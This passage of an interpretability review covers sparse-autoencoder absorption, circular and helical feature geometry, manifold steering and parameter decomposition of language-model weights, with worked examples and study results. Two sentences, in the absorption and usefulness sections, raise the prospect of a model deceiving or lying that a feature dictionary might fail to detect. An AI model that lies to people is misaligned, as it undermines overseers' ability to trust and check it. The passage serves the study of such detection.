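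Results can differ on larger problems. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Most of the data included pairs of parent and child features. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair under the study's strict definition. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with its best-matching latent, and far more latents than features were active. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Theorems about the best possible dictionary may therefore be of little use for predicting the dictionary that training produces.

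Chanin and colleagues give a clear example of absorption in a real model. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It agrees well with a linear probe for that property (F1 score of 0.81), but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

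Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter by more than 6 points in its output scores. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent had no significant effect. The "starts with S" information had therefore moved into this "short" latent, and the model was using it there.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, at average rates of up to about 35 per cent. It was more common in wide and very sparse dictionaries. The rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling in the earlier layers. The practical risk extends beyond spelling, since a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour could fail on particular cases without any sign in its most active examples.

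Absorption probably does not explain why training runs learn different features. Paulo and Belrose observe that sparser SAEs and longer training increase absorption but also make the features more similar across runs.

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, which Shi and colleagues call hedging: one latent merges several correlated features. In the same example, an SAE with only one latent, whose vector is *s*, misses *t* on "short" and has an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the vector 22.5 degrees towards *t* lowers the error to 0.059, so minimising reconstruction error alone leads to a mixture of the two features. A wider dictionary can prevent merging, but its extra latents allow more splitting and absorption. Shi and colleagues add that merging is a mistake only if the network itself keeps the features separate, which cannot be determined from reconstruction error.

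### Nested dictionaries, subspaces and usefulness

One response is to change the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains progressively larger groups of them to reconstruct the activation. The first group must reconstruct it without the later latents, so a specialised latent later in the order cannot make up for cases that a general latent in the first group misses.

In the example, suppose the first latent must also rebuild the activations alone, and its error is added to the loss. With separate latents, the first latent misses only *t* on "short", for an average error of 0.1. With full absorption, it does not fire there and misses *s* + *t*, for an average error of 0.2. Full absorption now adds 0.1 to the error and removes 0.1λ from the penalty, so it no longer lowers the loss if the penalty weight λ is below 1. A small amount of absorption, with δ equal to λ/2,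 still does. But as in the one-latent SAE, the first latent's error falls when its vector tilts towards *t*. Nesting can therefore reduce absorption but cause some merging.

Benchmark results for Matryoshka SAEs are encouraging, with reservations. Shi and colleagues report that widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every type of SAE in SAEBench except Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs also led on five of the eight measures at the larger width, though Chanin's later audit found some of those measures unreliable. But on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data with equally common features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered only 0.03 per cent of the true directions. Those features had no hierarchy for the nesting to match. Nesting also imposes a hierarchy when the SAE is trained on a language model, so a hierarchy among the latents does not show that the network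 uses one.

Another reply treats subspaces, rather than single directions, as the units. The mathematics is clearest for an autoencoder without an activation function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, in this case, every best solution for a given sample picks out the same subspace, and that only the training procedure determines the coordinates within it. The paper predicts, but does not prove, something similar for SAEs, with seeds agreeing more reliably on subspaces than on directions. Using subspaces has a serious drawback for a reductive account. The answer "somewhere in these 450 dimensions" is reproducible, but it doesn't name a unit that anyone could look for in a new text.

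Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to keep single latents by selecting the reproducible ones. They pooled latents from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Reproducibility is a useful filter because the stable share of latents collapsed when they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automated descriptions of that model's latents could still score well. But the filter cannot remove a bias shared by all runs. If every run uses the same penalty, that penalty favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" each time, so an absorbing latent could reappear in all of them.

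Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, conclude that units need only be useful for a purpose. They suggest trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. In their tests of how well a single latent detects a given property, the best width depended on the dataset. Others hope to avoid splitting by decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

The pragmatic view works well when the result of a task can be checked directly. If a latent helps to find mislabelled data or predicts the effect of an edit, it is useful whether or not it is canonical. The view does not work for claims that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. A dictionary without a latent for lying gives little support to that claim, because training with a different width or seed might have produced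 such a latent, or more specific latents might have absorbed the feature.

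## Describing features that form curves and subspaces

A sparse dictionary gives each latent one straight direction, along which it can only become stronger or weaker. This suits a property such as "the text is in French" better than it suits the months of the year, which form a cycle. If a network placed the months in order along a line, two neighbouring months, such as December and January, would end up at opposite ends.

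On a circle, every month can sit next to both of its neighbours. Number the months from 1 to 12 and put month *m* at an angle of 30*m* degrees, with coordinates (cos 30*m*°, sin 30*m*°). August is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87). Six months are half a turn, and 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of February. A network could compute this from the coordinates with the rule for adding angles:

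cos(240° + 180°) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(240° + 180°) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

Neither coordinate alone identifies the month, since April also has a first coordinate of −0.5. The smallest unit that identifies the month is the plane containing the circle, a two-dimensional subspace (all the weighted sums of two directions). A helix adds a third coordinate, height, that increases with each step. On a helix that turns once every ten steps, the numbers 4 and 14 have the same angle but different heights.

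### Finding a circle

Researchers who already suspect that the months form a shape can average the activations for each month and plot the averages along the directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched without choosing a concept first. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents pointing in neighbouring directions, so they grouped a dictionary's vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

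A two-dimensional cloud of points may be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle's coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. On softened versions of these tests, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The tests are purely statistical, and the researchers were unsure why they did not find more interpretable shapes.

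They then tested whether networks use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a network can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The SAE's plane also transferred well between layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the new answer ahead by 2.0 points of output score, compared with 2.6 for a plane fitted directly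 to the task. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted plane gave none.

### Month arithmetic without the month circle

Swapping the input day would change the answer however the network adds, so it can't show whether the network adds by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the addition itself in Llama 3.1 8B. They used ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, and searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect on the answer.

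At the last token, swapping the input month or the number of months to add worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time, so the addition seems to happen in that MLP. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

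At layer 18, Llama represents an ordinary sum. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, because August is month 8. Across the month prompts, this intervention produced the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never produced a month. Prompts with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. In the other direction, moving the result of "6+8=" into a month prompt made the model answer "February". So Llama first computes 8 + 6 = 14, and a later stage converts 14 into February.

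The sum does lie on circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The table shows why more than one period is useful.

| Period | Angle for 14 | Angle for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 144° | 180° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 54° |

The circle of period 100 separates 14 from 24 and 64 but barely from 15, while the circle of period 2 puts 14 and 15 on opposite sides. The researchers traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP left accuracy at 86 per cent. Switching off just the two neurons for period 2 moved probability from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

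This is compatible with the 2024 interventions, because the month circle can hold the input, and later the answer, without being used in the addition. The evidence comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Steering answers along the decimal circles also required making those features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers rely on more than the circles. How the model turns 14 into February remains unexplained.

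### Counting characters, and training a shape directly

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, even though it receives tokens rather than visible characters. The model adds up token lengths to count the characters since the last line break, and represents this count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. (Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds.) Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

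The final decision to break the line is linear. Suppose the line has room for 8 more characters and the next word has 10. If the network represents these two numbers along perpendicular directions, one weighted sum, 8 − 10 = −2, is enough to trigger a line break. Gurnee and colleagues supported their account with interventions and found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count.

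In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a helix, and three directions explain 96.8 per cent of the variance among these averages. Ablating those three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while ablating three random ones had almost no effect.

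They then used the shape to train the model. Most of the network stayed fixed while they adjusted a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA) to reduce this loss:

loss = average over values *v* of ‖μ̂ᵥ − μᵥ‖²/r₀² + λ(σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here μ̂ᵥ is the average position of the activations for the value *v*, and μᵥ is the ideal position for that value on the circle or helix. The scale r₀ is the spread of those averages in the original model. The second term controls σ, the scatter of the activations for a single value, relative to the original scatter σ₀. No term includes the model's answer.

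In the month-addition task, the targets were positions on decimal circles for the input month and the number of months to add. Training covered sums up to 24, and testing went up to 96. In the line-break task, training covered widths up to 150 characters, and testing went up to 300.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | Training on the shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, accuracy | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
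| Line breaks, average error | 13.5 characters | 4.6 characters | 7.3 characters |

These gains are good evidence that the earlier accounts had found something relevant to the tasks. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, month accuracy rose by only one point, to 37.3 per cent. Copying the improved helix reduced the line-breaking error only to 12.9. For months, they recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed most. Much of the benefit therefore came from changes outside the shape that the loss targeted. The method also needs labels, because the loss depends on the correct month number, offset or character count for each training prompt.

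### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values can leave the region that the network's activations normally occupy. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, for example, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path between them is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, well inside the circle where the ordinary activations lie.

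Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer and a second curve to the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts, then checked whether distances along the two curves agreed.

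Next, they steered between every pair of values in 50 steps and measured how far the outputs were from the second curve. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). With natural logarithms, this is 0.35 between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Tuesday.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
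|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones, on average, than steering along a straight path. Probability moved from one day to the next in order, whereas on straight paths it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

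This favours the curve over a single straight line, but the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate value, so an orderly sequence of outputs is not very surprising. Comparing the curve with short straight segments through the same averages would be a stricter test, because it would show whether the curve's smooth shape between the averages matters.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

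Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested those stretches for weekdays, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little there. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a small push at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the insensitive regions extended outwards from the centre like spokes.

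Points between two days on the circle might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts that ask for an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving it the same distance along a direction for lateness outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

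Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gap either. As prompts went from "always on Monday" towards an even split with another day, the activations moved inwards along one day's radius instead of around the circle. Ordinary web text also left the gap empty. Across 32,799 excerpts, the activations for one weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because context shifts all seven days together. After the researchers removed this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters remained.

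"Seven states in circular order" describes weekdays better than "a continuous ring". Gupta and colleagues do not consider the circular order meaningless, and they accept that low sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of a normal activation. Scores for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the sevenfold pattern. Since there are only seven days, the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

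### How a dictionary tiles a curve

A dictionary can represent a circle exactly with four latents that point right, up, left and down in the circle's plane. Most points then need two active latents. At 45 degrees, each has strength 0.71, for a sparsity penalty of 1.41. A dictionary can instead have many latents spaced around the circle and use only the one nearest each point, so the penalty never exceeds 1. This is called tiling, because each latent covers a small stretch of the curve. If the angle between the point and the nearest latent is *d*, the best strength is cos *d* and the squared error is sin² *d*. With 12 evenly spaced latents the largest error is sin² 15° = 0.067, and with 36 it is 0.008. A wide dictionary can make the error negligible while keeping the lower penalty.

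Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of it. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once and no small group accounts for the shape. They trained five types of SAE (ReLU with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each known shape, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so on average these SAEs showed dilution.

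When the inputs were years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so to every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. When the inputs were weekdays, individual latents were selective for particular days. A description of any one latent would therefore miss the overall structure of the calendar. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs with different seeds disagree partly because latents can tile the same curve in many ways.

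To reassemble a shape, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together. They used an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart, after accounting for how often each one fires and for the influence of the other latents. Latents that cover different parts of the same curve tend not to fire together. In a small test with three latents for each of three shapes, this method and a simpler measure of joint activity recovered the groups, but the cosine similarity between vectors, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. The Ising method also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to a mixture of things obscure the pattern.

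Tiling is a defect only if the network uses the shape as a whole. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one latent per day describes the seven states quite well and omits only their order.

### Shapes or linear subspaces?

Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks shapes are the right things to describe. Its researchers co-wrote the studies of month arithmetic, geometric training, steering and tiling. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". One of its examples is a curve of words that rhyme, more or less closely, with "-ore". An SAE reconstructs the curve from 23 latents with labels such as 'words beginning with "Port"' and "geometry descriptions involving triangle sides", and none of the labels suggests rhyme. Another example comes from a small network that predicts video frames of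 a car in a valley. Moving the activation along a curve moves the car smoothly up the hill, while moving it in a straight line blurs the car or makes it jump.

Critics reply that a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. The linear representation hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues state it, has two parts: every feature lies along a single line, and an activation is a sum of a few features. Circular features count against the first part but not the second. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them. Their revised hypothesis still adds features together, but allows some features to have several dimensions. Goodfire also acknowledges that "linear" has several meanings, some of which allow curves.

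The critics are right about what the circle refutes, but identifying only the plane leaves out which of its points the network normally uses. Steering through the centre shows that this omission matters. Claiming that a feature forms a continuous curve is a stronger claim than saying it lies in a plane, so it needs more evidence, and a good fit is not enough. *Capsule Lens* fits each concept with part of a cone between two distances from the origin. These regions contained about 94 per cent of new examples of their concepts. But in image tests with equal numbers of examples of the concept and of other things, the regions often contained nearly as many of the other things.

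Some structure can be described without a curve or a long list of separate features. A network that stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a plain sum of three number vectors could not distinguish it from 2, 7, 1. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives a structural account that uses only linear algebra, in which each item's vector is multiplied by a vector for its position before the results are added. As long as the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear readout for each position recovers the item there. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, the output was still correct 99.97 per cent of the time when activations built by this formula replaced the real ones. For simple sentences in large language models, the formula explained more than 60 per cent of the variance.

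Belief-state geometry gives a clearer case for continuous shapes because theory predicts the shape. Suppose a hidden process is equally likely to be in state A or B, and a token appears with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. After seeing the token, an ideal observer assigns probability 0.8 to A. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each new token moves that point. Points between the corners represent degrees of uncertainty.

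In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and other networks to predict the next token of such processes. For one with three states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a linear map plus a constant recovered that fractal from the activations. The same kind of map fitted much worse in networks with random weights. Riechers and colleagues also used processes that a single quantum bit can generate but no finite classical model of this kind can. The activations again contained the predicted shape, a disc, although the networks ran on ordinary computers. The networks were small and the data artificial, and the fits do not show that the networks use the beliefs.

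Subspaces can also be useful units when no curve is involved. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) asked whether a network keeps two tasks separate. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive science and compared two of the tasks. One is to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other is to judge which of two stimuli is stronger. For each network, they looked for one part of the activation whose removal harms only the first task and another whose removal harms only the second. They scored this separation, with zero meaning none.

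| Parts allowed | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two activation functions. In the tanh networks, single neurons do not separate the tasks at all, but a rotation reveals parts whose removal has partly separate effects on the tasks. Allowing rotations gives the search more chances to find a separation, but Saha and colleagues scored the removals on new data. They also report that image models separate content from style and that language models separate grammar from meaning. For those models, they checked whether the nearest neighbours in each subspace share the right property, which is weaker evidence than removing a subspace and observing which ability suffers.

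## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Dictionaries, curves and subspaces all describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for French text at layer 5 and another has a latent for French legal text at layer 6. The dictionaries don't show how the network gets from the first to the second, because they don't include the weights between the layers that perform this step.

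*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a layer of *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n arbitrary new features, even though the number of sparse features it can store grows exponentially with *n*. It can store that many because that many nearly perpendicular directions fit into its space.

The simplest version of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a layer must pass on 1,000 yes-or-no features in a new order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and a network that can be set to produce any of them needs different weights for each. For almost every order, the weights must therefore hold at least log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,529 bits. If each weight holds 4 bits and the weights form one *n* × *n* matrix, *n* must be at least 47. For 4,000 features it must be at least 103, so four times as many features need roughly twice the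 width. The same kind of limit applies to features that combine two others, such as "French and legal", even if the network is allowed to make some mistakes.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. In the simplest case, each new feature gets its own random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, so one neuron serves many features, and further steps remove the resulting interference.

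The bound covers yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once, and it is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. Shi and colleagues stress that it concerns networks that can be set to any task in a family. A single regular task may need far fewer weights, and nobody has shown which case a language model resembles. The result is still a good reason to look at the weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from it that models face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. If so, single neurons would be poor units for describing that computation.

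### How parameter decomposition works

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed on any input. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which is a column vector *u* multiplied by a row vector *v*ᵀ. It reads the activation *x* along *v*, giving the number *v*·*x*, and writes that multiple of *u*. (The paper calls these parts subcomponents and keeps "component" for groups of them, which it rarely uses. Both count as parameter components here.) For example, with a semicolon between rows:

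W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1] = A + B

A reads along (1, 1) and writes multiples of (2, 2), while B reads along (1, −1) and writes multiples of (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), A reads 2 and writes (4, 4), and B reads 0. On the input (1, −1), A reads 0, and B reads 2 and writes (2, −2). Each of these inputs needs only one component, although no entry of W is zero. A matrix can also have more components than rows or columns, so the method can describe computations on features in superposition.

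Learned components rarely add up to exactly W. If training finds [0.9 −0.9; −0.9 0.9] instead of B, adding a leftover term of [0.1 −0.1; −0.1 0.1] makes the sum exact. A penalty keeps this term small, and the method always treats it as unneeded, so the network should work without it.

A second network then takes in the activations from every layer and estimates each component's importance *g* at each token, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed). One penalty keeps the total importance low. Another grows slightly faster than the number of tokens *s* where a component is needed, roughly as s log₂(1 + s). This second penalty is 25.4 for one component needed at 8 tokens, but only 18.6 in total for two components needed at 4 tokens each. It therefore favours splitting a component that does two unrelated jobs.

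The last step tests the importance estimates. The method multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A needed component stays at full strength, an unneeded one can take any strength, and the network's output should barely change whatever the values of *r*. There are far too many combinations to try, so the method samples some at random and also searches, by gradient ascent, for the combination that damages the output most. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates until even that combination does little damage.

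Switching off all the unneeded components together would be a much weaker test. Consider another way to split the same matrix:

W = [4 0; 4 0] + [2 0; −2 0] + [−3 1; −1 3] = C + D + E

C gives the right output for (1, 1), D gives the right output for (1, −1), and E is the remainder. C and D only store these two answers. The table shows the outputs for (1, 1), whose correct output is (4, 4).

| Split | Only the needed component on | The needed component and the other input's component on | Everything on |
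|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| C + D + E | (4, 4) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |

Only the intermediate combination exposes the lookup table. The same test should discourage feature splitting, because narrow copies of one component would interfere with each other when several are active at once.

VPD is the group's third method of this kind. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025) introduced splitting the weights into sparsely used parts, but each part was as large as the whole network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) reduced the computation by using rank-one parts, and it tested the importance estimates with random combinations. At the scale of language models, random testing missed combinations that made the output worse than random, but a deliberate search could find them. VPD added that search to the training, along with the penalty on frequently needed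 components.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components, and a token needed 205 of them on average.

The table compares prediction losses. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model itself had the same loss.

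| What is on | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed components only | 2.94 | 12% |

The components therefore contain nearly everything in the model, but the needed ones alone perform like a model early in its training. The importance estimates also take a lot of compute. The network that produces them has roughly 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to describe.

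The worst-case results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 (identical predictions would give zero). It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so some combinations make the model's predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

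Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 100 unneeded components each add 0.1 or −0.1 to some output at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in either direction, but a search that keeps only the positive ones can reach about 5. To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in a batch, so the failure at 160 steps is hard to explain as noise in single texts. They are unsure how much robustness a decomposition needs, but suggest requiring enough for the ablations that people will actually perform.

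With each method's usual training, VPD raised the prediction loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the network's final output, while transcoders usually train on the activations at each layer. When transcoders also trained on the output, the best of them beat VPD. With 16 active latents per layer, they raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

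Those transcoders had received the original network's activations at every layer. When each received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. With VPD, the loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition, and also when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. This is good evidence that VPD depends less on the conditions of its training than the transcoders do, but not that it always gives the best reconstruction for its size.

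The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When the researchers varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the earlier 10,000). Transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested. In a second test, 57 per cent of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had several counterparts in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD components. That comparison is biased in VPD's favour, because its components often have no close counterpart in another run, and a component without one counts as unsplit.

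### Attention spread over several heads

The transcoder graphs described earlier leave attention patterns unexplained. VPD can split the attention weights as well. In each attention head, the current token produces a query vector and every earlier token produces a key vector, and their dot product helps determine how much information moves between the two positions. Once the query and key matrices are sums of components, this score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

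score = Σ (v_q · x_now)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_earlier)

The model also rotates the vectors according to the distance between the tokens, so the middle factor changes with distance.

In the model's second layer, one of the six heads gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query component and one key component. Both are needed on almost every token and have weights in several heads, although researchers would ordinarily call this head a "previous-token head" and study it by itself. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it strongly, while ablating other query components had no distinguishable effect.

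Other pairs are more selective. One links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", mostly in one head and partly in another. The pair is a crude detector, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A pronoun, a bracket and an edit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest components that still produce this answer and found six, in two pathways. One carries gender information from "princess" through the first MLP and the last attention layer. The other starts from the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

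The six components can produce the answer, but they are not the whole mechanism, because they do not suppress the pathways that lead to other answers. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the other components, the probability of the correct answer fell below 0.0005. Repeating the selection with that search included left 150 components and a worst-case probability of 0.443. For "The prince lost", the same procedure kept 160 components, 95 of which were also among the 150. The smallest set for "his" also had six components, and running the princess sentence with only those six gave "his", which suggests that the masculine pronoun is the default.

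The bracket example can be checked more directly. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the second layer's attention output components at "v" in the original model cuts this to 0.015. But when only the selected 158 components are on, the same ablation leaves the probability near 1. With the damaging search, it falls to 0.021, close to the original model's behaviour. Finding circuits by switching everything else off may therefore miss much of the computation. When the third layer's attention output components are ablated instead, the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer distinguishes which kind, and the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

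Researchers can also edit components by hand. In the 2×2 example, replacing B's write vector with (0, 3) changes W to [2 2; 5 −1]. The output for (1, 1) is still (4, 4), but the output for (1, −1) changes from (2, −2) to (0, 6). Bushnaq and colleagues similarly edited a component that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", making it write towards the letter "o" so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces.

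Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adapters trained for the same purpose. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the edit in text near the emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples caused fewer than the edit in both. The edit's advantage is that it needs no labelled examples once someone has found the component. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, in which a few components deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

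### What the components leave unsettled

The model is tiny by current standards, and Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few of its behaviours. They use rank-one matrices and a penalty on frequent use, which they regard as stand-ins for a general measure of computational simplicity that nobody has. A different measure could divide the same weights into different components.

The components also interact in ways the circuit diagrams do not describe. Suppose one component contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1. Together they give an output of 1, but alone the first gives 2 and the second gives 0, so their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. The diagrams summarise each interaction as a single number, based on how the output responds to small changes on one input. They show where information flows, but they do not contain enough information to calculate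 the model's answer. A preliminary analysis suggests the interactions in the MLPs are simpler than they might have been.

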